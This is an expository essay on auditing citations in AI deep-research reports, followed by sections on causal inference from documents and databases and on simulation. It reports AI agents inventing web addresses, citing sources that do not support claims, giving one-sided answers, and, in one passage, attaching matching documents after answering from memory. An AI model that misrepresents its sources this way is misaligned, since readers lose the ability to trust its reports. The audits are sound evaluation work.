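An agent can find the right trials and still misreport them. Readers can catch these errors by comparing the report with its cited sources, but a long report can have more than a hundred links, and few readers will check them all. Several groups of researchers have therefore audited the citations in such reports, mostly using language models as judges.

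### Five checks on one claim

Suppose the report for the lake town contains the sentence "In a shallow lake with carp, one dose cut phosphorus by 80% for three years", followed by a link to another town's website. A reader could check five things:

- Does the link open? If it doesn't, the other town may simply have reorganised its website.
- Does the source exist? A model can put together an address from familiar parts, such as the town's name and the word "phosphorus", that has never led anywhere.
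- Is the source on the topic? The link could open a page about boating permits.
- Does it support the claim? The page could report an 80% drop in the first summer and add that most of the phosphorus was back by the third.
- Does the report include the evidence that matters? The page may match the claim exactly while four other towns with carp saw no lasting effect, and the report may leave them out.

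A hurried reader will probably notice the problem with citing a page about boating permits but miss the problem with citing the page about phosphorus returning, because the second page is about the right lake and contains the number 80.

Link validity is the share of cited URLs that open a real page. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the claim, though studies differ on the exact rule.

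### Citation precision and recall

Precision is the share of a report's citations that point to a source supporting the statement, and recall is the share of all the supporting citations its listed sources allow that the report includes. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) gives the example of an answer with seven citations, four of which point to a source that supports the statement. Its precision, which the paper calls citation accuracy, is 4/7, or 57%. Comparing every statement with every listed source turns up ten pairs in which the source supports the statement, and the answer cites four of them, so its recall is 40%.

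"Citation recall" has at least two other meanings. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the share of claims that their cited sources support, counting only claims that need a citation. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) uses it for the share of the relevant papers that the report cites.

Suppose the lake report has ten factual sentences. Eight have one citation each, and six of those citations support their sentences. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall as Hirsch and colleagues define it is 6/10, or 60%. If five towns have published trials and the report cites two, recall as Chaganti defines it is 40%.

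An agent can raise its citation precision by citing less. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which uses citation scores as a training reward, gives a sentence without a citation full marks for precision. But if the sentence states a fact that needs a source, its recall and combined score are both zero.

### Addresses that never existed

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) examine whether systems that can search the web still invent sources. They mention a New York lawyer whom a court sanctioned in 2023 for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. They used a program to request every web address cited in answers to the DeepResearch Bench questions by ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. When an address failed, they checked the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and classed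 the address as invented if the archive had no copy from any date.

Depending on the system, 5–18% of the links failed and 3–13% were apparently invented, meaning that they seemed never to have existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research gave 113 links per question, of which 18.5% failed and 13.3% seemed invented. OpenAI Deep Research gave 41 links per question, of which 10.1% failed and 3.5% seemed invented.

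Most of the failed links from OpenAI's agent had an archived copy, which suggests that the agent found real pages through an outdated index. None of the failed links from four OpenAI chat models with search had an archived copy, so these models may have written the addresses from memory. But each of the four gave only about 300 to 400 links.

Rao and colleagues call their estimates of invented web addresses lower bounds, but this isn't entirely convincing, because a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented. The data are older than the paper's date suggests, since the two deep-research agents come from 2025.

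In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions from experts in 32 fields. Of the 168,021 web addresses they cited, 8.2% failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare.

### Real papers that don't support the claim

An invented web address usually leads nowhere, so a reader will notice it. But PubMed, the main database of medical research, identifies papers by number, and a wrong number will often belong to another paper.

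Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, describes a model that reported a vaccine's effectiveness as about 91% and cited a PubMed ID for the claim. The ID belonged to a study of eye disease that never mentions a vaccine, although the claim was roughly correct and the model had named the right trial in its text.

Jeong built a set of 12,553 biomedical questions with no known answers, so an agent can't pass by reproducing an expected source. The agents had access to ten biomedical databases. Of their 4,863 citations, only 0.7% didn't lead to a real paper. Among the rest, 15.9% led to a paper that didn't support the claim when a language model judged them, and 10.6% when a model from a different family did. Jeong leaves a comparison with human medical experts to future work, so the true rate could lie outside this range.

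Agents also tended to stop using their databases on the hardest questions. Blocking tool access barely changed the score of the model that did this most often.

### Pages that are on the topic but don't support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked links, topics and support separately. The researchers, from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, had 14 models write cited reports on questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. A program split each report into sentences and matched each sentence with its links. Language models then judged whether each linked page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

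For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the cited links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic. But the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims. Three open models scored between 24% and 51% on this measure, and most of their attempts produced no usable citations.

Onweller and colleagues say they used 130 questions, but the sample may be smaller. Every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which doesn't fit 130 questions per model.

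Venkit and colleagues found a similar range with a different method. They put 303 questions to nine public systems through the web pages that ordinary users see, and GPT-5 judged whether each source supported each statement. As of August 2025, citation accuracy for the deep-research systems was roughly 40–80%.

Some figures look doubtful. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the table and 40.3% in the text, and GPT-5's deep-research mode gets exactly 87.5% on three different measures. The finding that many citations fail doesn't depend on these numbers, but comparisons between products might.

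*DRACO* (2026) comes from Perplexity, which sells one of the products tested. Its 100 tasks started as real requests from Perplexity's users, and 26 outside experts helped write the grading criteria. Scores for citation quality ranged from 42% to 65%, and Perplexity's agent came first. Perplexity sent a task back to the experts for revision if its agent scored above 90% on it, which worked against its own product. The citation criteria mainly concern whether a report cites primary documents, so a report could lose points for citing an accurate newspaper article about a trial instead of the trial itself.

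Citation scores in DeepResearch Bench are much higher, at 78–94% according to Rao and colleagues. They note that the benchmark assumes the cited URLs can be retrieved.

### Why the figures differ

| Study | What it counts | Judge | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong | Citations that lead to a real paper | Two language models, separately | 84% or 89% |
| Venkit and colleagues | Pairs of a statement and a source it cites | GPT-5 | About 40–80% |
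| Onweller and colleagues | Pairs of a sentence and a source | A language model | 39–77%, leading models |
| *DRACO* | Weighted criteria, mainly about primary sources | Gemini 3 Pro | 42–65% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentences that need a citation | GPT-5 mini | 7–59% |

These percentages have different denominators. A factual sentence with no citation lowers the score in Hirsch and colleagues' study but doesn't affect the score in Jeong's, which covers only citations that exist.

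It is also not obvious which sentences a citation covers. In DEER, Han and colleagues distinguish six types of claim, including those with their own citation and those that rely on one elsewhere in the same section or in an earlier section. Onweller and colleagues apply a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If an agent added the link to support only the last of three sentences, the other two may count as errors.

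The judge can make an even larger difference. When *DRACO* replaced Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.2 as the judge, overall scores fell by 15 to 24 points, although the same systems stayed at the top. Some papers also require stricter judging than others. *CompareDR* (2026) has a separate verdict for a source that supports only part of a claim, while Onweller and colleagues' judge could give only 1 or 0, and gave 0 when uncertain.

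Human labels don't completely settle such disagreements. Venkit and colleagues compared their judge with people on 100 checks and found only a moderate correlation (0.62). Experts also make mistakes when they label a claim only once. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) let a checking program challenge existing labels with evidence and had an auditor settle each dispute. After four rounds, experts' accuracy on a set of claims with known answers reached 90.9%.

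Paywalls also complicate checking citations, and studies handle blocked pages differently. Onweller and colleagues count a blocked page as a failed link. Rao and colleagues don't. When they used a real browser to check a sample of pages that had blocked their program, 99.7% were live or behind a barrier on a working site. Venkit and colleagues leave out the roughly 15% of pages they couldn't read. Hirsch and colleagues avoid the problem by using the copies that the agent retrieved. How a study handles blocked pages matters most for scientific claims, because academic publishers often block automated visitors.

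The models also come from different periods. The newest named ones date from the first half of 2026, so current systems may do better. For these reasons, a product that scores 60% in one study isn't necessarily worse than one that scores 75% in another.

### More searching and weaker citations

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two models could search, from 2 tool calls to 150. The share of claims that the cited pages supported fell for both:

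| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper describes this as an average fall of about 42%, but the figure is in percentage points. It is the mean of a 62-point fall for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point fall for Claude Opus 4.6. In relative terms, the average score fell by more than half. Throughout, more than 92% of links opened and more than 92% of pages were on topic.

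Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload, in which a model is more likely to mix up sources when it has more of them to combine. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The summaries that agents make during long runs could also be a cause, since they can easily omit a detail like "in the first summer". GPT-5.4's last drop, from 37% to 17%, comes after a long stretch of much smaller changes and may be partly noise.

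A report with a lower share of supported claims can still contain more of them. A short report with 10 claims, 80% of them supported, has 8 supported claims, while a long report with 40 claims at 58% has about 23. The long report includes more of other towns' experience, but it also includes about 17 claims that the town shouldn't rely on, with no indication of which ones they are.

Chaganti's experiment suggests that reading more of each source raises the share of supported claims, the opposite of the effect of reading more sources. He had a small model on a laptop write 63 cited briefs from a fixed collection of 1,062 papers. The share of supported claims rose from 45% to 58% when he gave the model 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400. He tested only one small model, and the longest extracts were still only about a page. One simple explanation for the result is that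 short extracts often leave out the sentence needed to support a claim.

### Leaving out the evidence that matters

Reading more of each source hardly changed which sources Chaganti's model cited. For each brief, he took a real article on the same question and checked what share of its references the model also cited. The share was about 40%, however much text the model saw. When he gave the model those references directly, it cited about 60% of them, but its claims were no better supported. So citation accuracy can be the same whether or not an agent has found the important papers.

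An author's reference list is an imperfect guide to what matters, since authors also leave things out. Venkit and colleagues tested for omission differently, using 168 debate questions that lean towards one answer, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" They called an answer one-sided unless it included points both for and against. Most deep-research systems gave one-sided answers to more than half of these questions, although one You.com mode never did. GPT-5's deep-research mode could argue either side of the same debate, depending on how the user phrased the question.

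The lake town could easily make this mistake. If it asks "Why does phosphorus binding work in shallow lakes?", it may get a report full of accurate citations to the successful trials.

### Where the errors enter

A deep-research system often passes information through several models before anyone reads it. Hirsch and colleagues traced errors through three open systems, including Nvidia's AI-Q. In AI-Q, searcher models condense web pages, researcher models turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator model assembles the final report. The team compared sentences sampled from each model's output with that model's input, using 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench.

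The team distinguishes four kinds of error. The orchestrator can hallucinate, for example by writing that an 80% drop occurred "for three years" when the notes give it only "in the first summer". It can repeat a note that never had a citation, or drop a citation that the note did have. It can also combine a phosphorus figure from one source with information about carp from another and cite only one of them.

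Only 3.8% of AI-Q's extracts from a single page had a mistake, compared with 62.0% of its summaries of several pages and 70.8% of the sentences in its researchers' notes. The orchestrator made mistakes in 30.9% of its sentences, yet 84.7% of the errors in the final reports traced back to it. About 31% of these final-report errors were hallucinations, and the rest involved missing or incomplete citations.

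The orchestrator's share is high partly because the tracing works backwards from the finished report and stops at the first model that made an error. If a researcher invents a number and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the tracing counts only the orchestrator's error. The automatic verdicts matched those of human annotators for 76% of 50 sentences.

In TrajectoryKit, a system built on a much smaller model, cited sources supported only 7.1% of the sentences that needed support. The orchestrator typically attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source. Even so, its report quality score was competitive with MS-Agent's, whose citation recall was 28.5%, so readers could not have detected the weak support from how well the reports read.

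### Repairs

Broken links are the easiest fault to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests an address and looks it up in the Wayback Machine, then let them correct their own citations on 435 questions. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10–20% of addresses, mostly because of paywalls and blocked visits. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the program but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged.

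A link checker doesn't test whether a page supports the claim that cites it. If the checker flags a dead link for a claim about a lake in a particular year, the model may replace it with a working page about the same lake in a different year. The link score would improve even though the new page doesn't support the claim.

Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q meant to improve how well sources support its reports. One replaced the researchers' notes with the original extracts, so that the orchestrator worked from text with fewer errors. The other added a one-sentence instruction telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. On 50 questions, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the extracts and 69.6% with the instruction. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and 91.0% with the instruction, while report quality stayed about the same.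 The recall gains are not much larger than the standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so a larger test is needed to check them.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) uses a longer instruction of this kind, under which the agent must give the conditions behind each finding and avoid conclusive language that the sources don't justify. For the lake claim, the agent would have to keep "in the first summer".

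Another option is to check the finished draft. Chaganti tested programs that removed unsupported claims, rewrote them or attached them to better sources. All three raised the share of supported claims by a similar amount, but none improved his combined measure, which multiplies that share by the share of relevant papers cited. Removing an unsupported claim doesn't add relevant papers that the agent never found.

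Asking an agent to revise its own report can make the citations worse. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), OpenAI's agent lost an average of 7 supported claims and 11 citations during revision. Another agent, Sonar Deep Research, produced reports with no citations 68% of the time after reflecting on its own draft.

### What a misread source costs

An agent that misreads its sources loses part of the experience they record, even if its search was perfect.

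In the earlier lake calculation, with 100 at stake either way, a search that was right 75% of the time closed 37.5% of the gap between acting blind and running a decisive experiment. Suppose the published trials are that reliable, but the agent reverses their conclusion one time in five. Its report is then right 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of the time, where the second term counts wrong conclusions that the agent reverses into right ones. Acting only on a favourable report is worth 0.6 × 65 − 0.4 × 35 = 25, compared with 20 for acting blind. The search now closes 12.5% of the gap, and it would close none of it if the agent reversed three conclusions in ten.

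None of the audits measures how often agents reverse a conclusion, and a failed citation is usually less serious. The page may lack one detail, or the claim may be true and the link wrong, as with the vaccine. Using Onweller and colleagues' 39–77% directly in this calculation would therefore be a mistake. The town needs to know how often an error would change its decision. Reporting one summer as three years might change it, but getting the other lake's name wrong wouldn't.

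An agent can also cite a source that supports its claim without having learned the claim from that source. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wallat and others in which a model answered from memory and then attached a matching document in up to 57% of its citations. This does little harm if the remembered answer was right. But an agent that looks for pages that match what it already believes is less likely to discover that it was wrong, and discovering errors is the main thing the town would want from an experiment.

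Finally, an agent can accurately cite a study whose conclusion is wrong. The other town's page may correctly report that phosphorus fell by 80% after the treatment, but if a drought that year stopped fertiliser from washing into the lake, the chemical might have done nothing. The agent's sentence would still pass all five checks if no better trial existed.

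## What documents and databases reveal about the effects of actions

An agent that learns from documents and databases often has to estimate an action's effect from data collected for other purposes, such as another town's phosphorus readings from a drought year.

### Two models with the same data

Imagine a record with two columns, X and Y. In half of the rows both are 0, and in the other half both are 1. At least two models could have produced it:

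- A fair coin sets X, and X sets Y.
- A fair coin sets both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y.

Suppose someone now forces X to be 1. In the first model, Y will also be 1. In the second, Y still follows the coin, so it will be 1 with probability one half. A million more rows of the old record wouldn't help distinguish the models, because both predict the same rows. Ten forced trials would almost settle the question, since under the second model the chance of getting Y = 1 in all ten is only 1 in 1,024.

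In the lake, X could be a year with plenty of water plants and Y a year with clear water. If plants clear the water, the town should grow more of them. If dry weather is instead good for both, planting more won't clear the water.

Watching can even suggest the opposite of the truth. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, invent a disease that some people can naturally resist. A drug helps resistant patients and kills the others. Only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and doctors give the drug mainly to people with that symptom. These are the survival rates that follow from their numbers:

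| Patients | With the drug | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| As the doctors actually prescribed | 74% | 32% |
| If everyone, or no one, took it | 25% | 40% |
| High blood pressure (24% of patients) | 100% | 70% |
| Normal blood pressure (76% of patients) | 2% | 31% |

The drug looks excellent in the first row only because most of the people who took it were resistant. An analyst who knows that doctors prescribe it based on blood pressure can compare patients within each blood-pressure group and then weight the groups by size. That gives 0.24 × 100% + 0.76 × 2%, or about 25%, with the drug and about 40% without it, which is correct. So observational data can be enough if the analyst knows how the doctors chose whom to treat.

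### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. Bareinboim and colleagues describe them as seeing, doing and imagining:

- *Seeing*: how likely is clear water in a year with many plants? In symbols, this is P(Y | X).
- *Doing*: how likely is clear water if the town plants them? This is P(Y | do(X)), where "do" marks an intervention.
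- *Imagining*: the town planted nothing last year and the water was green. Would it have been clear if the town had planted?

An experiment can show what an action does, but it can't always show what would have happened if someone had acted differently. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) points out that researchers can't go back to people who took a drug and see how they would have fared without it.

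The *causal hierarchy theorem* of Bareinboim and colleagues makes the separation between the levels precise for structural causal models. Such a model is a set of equations that give each variable's value from its causes, together with probabilities for the background factors. For almost every model, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at higher levels unanswered. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The separation between seeing and doing has no exceptions, because for any model there is another that fits every observation equally well but predicts a different effect for some intervention.

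Bareinboim and colleagues note that neither more computing time nor more data of the same kind overcomes this limit. The theorem applies to someone who has data but no knowledge of the causes behind them, and they warn against reading it as a general impossibility result. One fact about how doctors prescribe was enough to make the drug analysis work, and in parts of physics and molecular biology scientists know the mechanisms well enough to compute an intervention's effect directly.

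### Documents also report experiments

One objection to applying the theorem to a reading agent is that documents also report other people's experiments. They describe mechanisms too, and sometimes include the kind of fact that fixed the drug analysis, such as a guideline that doctors should prescribe by blood pressure. An agent that reads them has second-level knowledge without having intervened on anything.

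This objection is correct. The fact that an agent only reads doesn't prove that it can't learn about causes. The theorem limits what the agent can learn from the town's own monthly measurements, but not what it can learn from towns that dosed their lakes.

The agent has to distinguish experimental evidence from observational evidence. A finding that treated lakes were clearer could come from a trial that chose the treated lakes at random, or from a survey in which richer towns both bought the chemical and repaired their sewers, so that the repairs could explain the clearer water. Even a perfect trial was run on other lakes, and its result may not hold for the lake the agent is asked about.

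### When a result carries over

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define *transportability* as a licence to transfer an effect learned from experiments to a new population that researchers can only observe. In their example, researchers have tested a treatment in a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to use it in New York, where people are older.

Suppose the treatment works for 80% of people under 50 and 40% of older people, and that three quarters of people in Los Angeles are under 50. The trial there will find an overall success rate of 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%. If only a quarter of New Yorkers are under 50, the prediction for New York is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. In general:

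P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here *z* is the age group and the star marks New York. The first factor comes from the trial and the second from a census, so nobody needs to run an experiment in New York. But the formula assumes that people of the same age respond the same way in both cities, and this causal assumption needs some justification.

Now suppose neither city recorded age. Both recorded how well people speak the language, which has no influence on the treatment but tends to vary with age. The language scores in New York differ from those in Los Angeles. Perhaps New Yorkers are older, in which case the right prediction is still 50%. Or perhaps the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers learn the language earlier, in which case the right prediction is 70%. The recorded data don't show which explanation is right, so the Los Angeles result can't be used to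 predict New York's until someone finds out why the scores differ.

In the lake example, depth could take the place of age. If the chemical works equally well in all lakes of the same depth, the agent can take the published results for each depth and reweight them to match the town's lake. Carp are a harder problem. If none of the treated lakes had carp, the agent has no results to reweight and has to reason from what it knows about carp and mud.

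Pearl and Bareinboim also consider a quantity that lies between the treatment and the outcome, as phosphorus lies between the chemical and clear water. Here the agent would have to weight the published results by how phosphorus *responds to the chemical* in the new lake. The town's old measurements can't provide that, but a small test in one bay could. If water with a given amount of phosphorus is equally clear in every lake, the town might get its answer in weeks instead of waiting several summers to see whether the algae return.

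### LaLonde's test of economists' methods

Researchers can test how well databases replace experiments by choosing a question that a trial has already answered and trying to get the same answer without the trial's control group. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews the best-known such test, which the economist Robert LaLonde published in 1986.

LaLonde used data from the National Supported Work programme, which gave up to 12 months of job training to people with very poor prospects, including high-school dropouts and former offenders. The evaluators had randomly assigned about half of the people they studied to a control group. Comparing the two groups showed that training raised 1978 earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women.

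LaLonde then kept the trainees but replaced the control group with people from two national surveys. He used seven statistical methods that economists relied on at the time and six versions of the comparison group. Many of the estimates were large and negative, which would mean that training had made people poorer. The estimates also varied widely between methods, and tests of how well each method fitted the data gave little help in choosing between them. More elaborate methods, which modelled who joins such programmes, came somewhat closer to the experimental result but were still unreliable.

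Most of the men in the surveys were unlike the men in the trial. The men in the trial had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with about $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other. The men in the surveys were also around ten years older and much more likely to be married. A simple equation doesn't adjust well for such differences when the groups barely overlap.

In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba got much closer to the trial's answer. They worked with the men whose 1974 earnings were also on record, for whom the trial's estimate was $1,794. They used each man's background to estimate his probability of being in the programme, compared trainees with survey members who had similar probabilities, and discarded survey members who resembled no trainee. *A Python Library For Empirical Calibration* (2019) also comes close with a different method, reweighting one of the surveys to match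 the trainees on 52 characteristics, and gets $1,571. The difference of about $200 is small relative to the uncertainty in the trial's estimate, which is based on only 445 men and has a 95% confidence interval from $479 to $3,110.

Imbens and Xu find that modern methods agree with one another once the groups overlap, but that the survey comparisons generally fail *placebo tests*, which repeat the analysis on an outcome that the action can't have affected, such as earnings in 1975, before the training. If the trainees still seem to differ from their matches, the groups probably differ in some way that the data don't record, and an answer that looks correct may be partly luck. An agent could run the same check on lake data by testing whether phosphorus was already falling in the towns that bought the chemical the year before they bought it. It should do this routinely, because it won't have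 a trial result to compare its answer with.

### Drug trials and insurance records

In RCT-DUPLICATE, a larger and more recent test, researchers tried to reproduce 32 randomised drug trials using American insurance claims. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results. For each trial, the researchers recorded the eligibility criteria, the treatments compared and the outcome measured. They then searched the claims for patients who met the criteria and had just started one of the drugs, and matched the two groups on more than 100 characteristics. To avoid adjusting the method until it gave the known answer, they registered every protocol publicly before comparing outcomes.

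Matching made a large difference in some cases. In the data for LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, patients on the drug had 43% fewer heart problems and deaths than the comparison group before matching and 18% fewer after it. The trial itself had found 13% fewer.

Half of the emulations copied the trial's design closely, and they agreed with the trials much better than the rest:

| Measure of agreement | All 32 | 16 close emulations | 16 others |
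|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the effects | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Fully or partly the same verdict on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |

The overall correlation depends heavily on a few unusual trials, and removing one or two of them can move it anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86. The team also decided what counted as "close" after seeing results, which could exaggerate the contrast. However, two of the trials were still running when the team made its estimates, and their results later matched the database on all three of the project's yes-or-no measures, though two successes are too few to prove much.

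The worst mismatch was with IMPACT, a trial of a treatment for lung disease. It found that the treatment lowered the rate of the outcome by 15%, while the insurance claims showed a 13% increase, and both results were statistically significant. The trial made some patients stop their usual medicine when it began, which can temporarily worsen the disease. Ordinary patients rarely do this, so the two studies partly measured different effects. Claims also don't list drugs given in hospital, so for three heart trials that started treatment there, the database analysis began only when a patient collected a prescription after discharge, and it missed everyone who had died by then.

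A follow-up analysis of 29 of the trials, *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, traced much of the disagreement to three features: treatment that began in hospital, patients who had to stop an earlier medicine, and drugs that took a long time to work. This is useful because an agent can check for such features before anyone runs a trial.

The 32 trials were a favourable selection, since the team chose ones that claims data seemed able to reproduce. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, pooled 106 such comparisons from 49 studies, including RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 closest emulations. Individual results look worse when studies are not designed to copy a trial. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* combines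 29 reviews of observational drug studies, many of them of this kind. On average their effects were close to those of trials, with a median ratio of 0.92, but 43.2% of the comparisons met the review's definition of an extreme difference, so the close average gives an agent little assurance about any single decision.

By the earlier lake calculation, with 100 at stake either way, evidence that is right 94% of the time closes 85% of the gap between acting without evidence and running a decisive experiment, while evidence that is right 56% of the time closes none of it. These figures are only illustrative, because agreement about statistical significance isn't the same as being right about a decision. But they suggest that a database can be nearly as good as an experiment when it records the right people, treatments and outcomes, and useless when it doesn't.

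### What the record leaves out

All of this assumes that the agent can see the relevant results. Researchers and towns are often less keen to write up a failure than a success, which leads to *publication bias*. Suppose that 20 towns have used the chemical and it worked in 10 of them. Nine of the successful towns publish a report, but only three of the others do. Even if the agent reads all 12 reports correctly, it will estimate a success rate of 75% when the true rate is 50%.

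Researchers can also leave out analyses. LaLonde's seven methods and six comparison groups allow 42 estimates of a single effect, and someone who published only the most attractive one could mislead readers without reporting a false number. Public registration helps with both problems because it shows what researchers planned before they knew the result. But in the review by Wang and colleagues, only 17 of the 49 studies had a publicly registered protocol. An agent can look for other traces of missing results, such as a council's order for a chemical that no later report mentions.

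Some published results are wrong and can't be replicated, even when the researchers were honest. Suppose researchers test 100 additives, of which 10 work. Their tests detect 8 of those 10, but also give a false positive for 5% of the 90 that don't work, which is 4 or 5 more. Over a third of the positive results are then false. An agent that knows this can put less weight on a single surprising study and more on a result that several groups have found independently. But if nobody has repeated a study, the agent can't tell by reading whether its result is false.

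The record also lacks *tacit knowledge*, the skills that people have but never write down. A report may state that a contractor "applied the chemical evenly". The contractor may have learned over many lakes how fast to drive the boat and when the wind is too strong, without thinking of these as part of the method. Another town that follows the report exactly could get a worse result. The agent could ask the contractor, but some skills are hard to put into words.

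Databases can also mislead when they omit what skilled people based their decisions on. In an invented drug example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the doctors chose well whom to treat, and about 90% of the untreated survivors would have died if they had taken the drug. Suppose the doctors had judged patients by eye and recorded nothing about blood pressure. An agent with only the prescriptions and deaths would see 74% survival with the drug and 32% without it, and might recommend the drug for everyone. Overall survival would then fall from 44% to 25%.

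### Kosmos

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) describes an agent of the same name, from the company Edison Scientific, that combines reading with data analysis. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad goal, and it works for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it runs several copies of a data-analysis agent and a literature-search agent, stores summaries of their findings, and uses the summaries to choose the next tasks. The paper calls this store a "world model", but it is a shared memory that doesn't simulate anything. In an average run, the agent reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Every statement in its final reports cites either a paper or the code behind it.

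To measure accuracy, the team took 102 statements from three reports. Experts tried to confirm each one with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the source that Kosmos had cited:

| Kind of statement | Share the experts judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% |
| All | 79.4% |

The percentages correspond to 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements. With only 19 synthesis statements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 80%. Still, it makes sense that synthesis is the weakest part, because the agent has to go beyond what a paper or calculation shows directly, and often has to decide what caused what.

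The experts accepted a statement from data analysis if they could reproduce it, so the higher score for these statements doesn't show that they are a reliable guide to action. LaLonde's negative estimates would pass the same test, since anyone with his data and methods would get the same numbers, but they were badly wrong about the effect of training.

In one run, Kosmos received unpublished measurements from the brains of mice in three groups. In two of the groups, researchers had activated certain brain cells, which normally cools the animals, but they had kept one of those two groups warm. Kosmos concluded that cooling mainly changed how the brain handles nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and that the brain was recycling them. The researchers had reached the same conclusion, and the sizes of the main changes Kosmos found matched theirs almost exactly.

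Kosmos could get that far because someone else had done the experiment. It then ruled out the possibility that the brain was making new nucleotides, but Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data couldn't settle this. The data gave the amount of each substance at a single moment, not how fast the brain was producing it, so someone would have to measure more mice to find out.

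## Which systems can be simulated accurately

Kosmos couldn't measure more mice, and the lake agent can't test its dose. Agents like these can simulate an experiment they can't run, but how much they learn depends on what connects the simulator to the real system.

### Exact copies, known laws and learned patterns

Some simulators are exact copies. A chess program follows the same rules as a chess tournament, so a forced checkmate that an agent finds in the program also works on a real board. An agent can also test a repair to a company's payroll software on a replica of the company's server. A result from an exact copy proves as much as a trial of the real system, but a replica of a server may not be exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same algorithm can give different results on another machine or with another compiler, the program that translates source code into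 machine instructions. The replica might also lack an employee record that crashes the real server.

Nobody can make a copy of a lake, but scientists know many of the laws that govern it and can write them as equations simple enough for a computer to solve. For example, a mechanistic simulator might divide the lake into boxes and give each box a single temperature and phosphorus level. Anything smaller than a box, such as a carp stirring up mud, has to be approximated by a rough rule. If the laws, simplifications and starting measurements are right, the lake will respond as the simulator predicts. The advantage of this approach is that the laws also apply to actions nobody has tried, such as a first dose of a treatment.

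A learned simulator learns patterns from data, without anyone writing down the laws that govern the system. Its predictions reflect what usually happened in similar cases, so their accuracy depends on how closely those cases match the new one. A model trained on untreated lakes may predict next summer's algae well but be useless for predicting the effect of a chemical dose. A language model that predicts what a chemical will do to a lake is also a learned simulator, trained mostly on text.

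Many simulators combine physical laws with patterns learned from data. Some climate researchers use neural networks to model clouds, which are too small and complicated for their equations to represent. The philosopher Kawamleh, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, doubts that these networks are as reliable as models based on physical causes.

### Verification and validation

*Verification* checks that a program solves its equations correctly. *Validation* checks that the equations describe the real system well enough for the purpose.

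Suppose the agent assumes that the chemical removes phosphorus at a monthly rate of half the amount present. If *P* is the phosphorus level and *t* the time in months, the equation is d*P*/d*t* = −0.5*P*. Starting from 100 micrograms per litre, the exact answer after two months is 100 × e⁻¹, or 36.8. A simulator approximates this in steps, treating the rate as constant during each step:

| Length of a step | Computed phosphorus after two months |
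|---|---|
| 1 month | 25.0 |
| Half a month | 31.6 |
| A tenth of a month | 35.8 |
| A hundredth of a month | 36.7 |

The agent can do this verification entirely on a computer. It reduces the simulation's step size until the result converges, and compares the result with an exact solution where one exists.

If carp stir up another 20 micrograms per litre each month, the real level after two months will be about 62. Changing the step length cannot reveal this error, because the program is correctly solving an equation that leaves out the carp, so someone has to measure the lake to find it.

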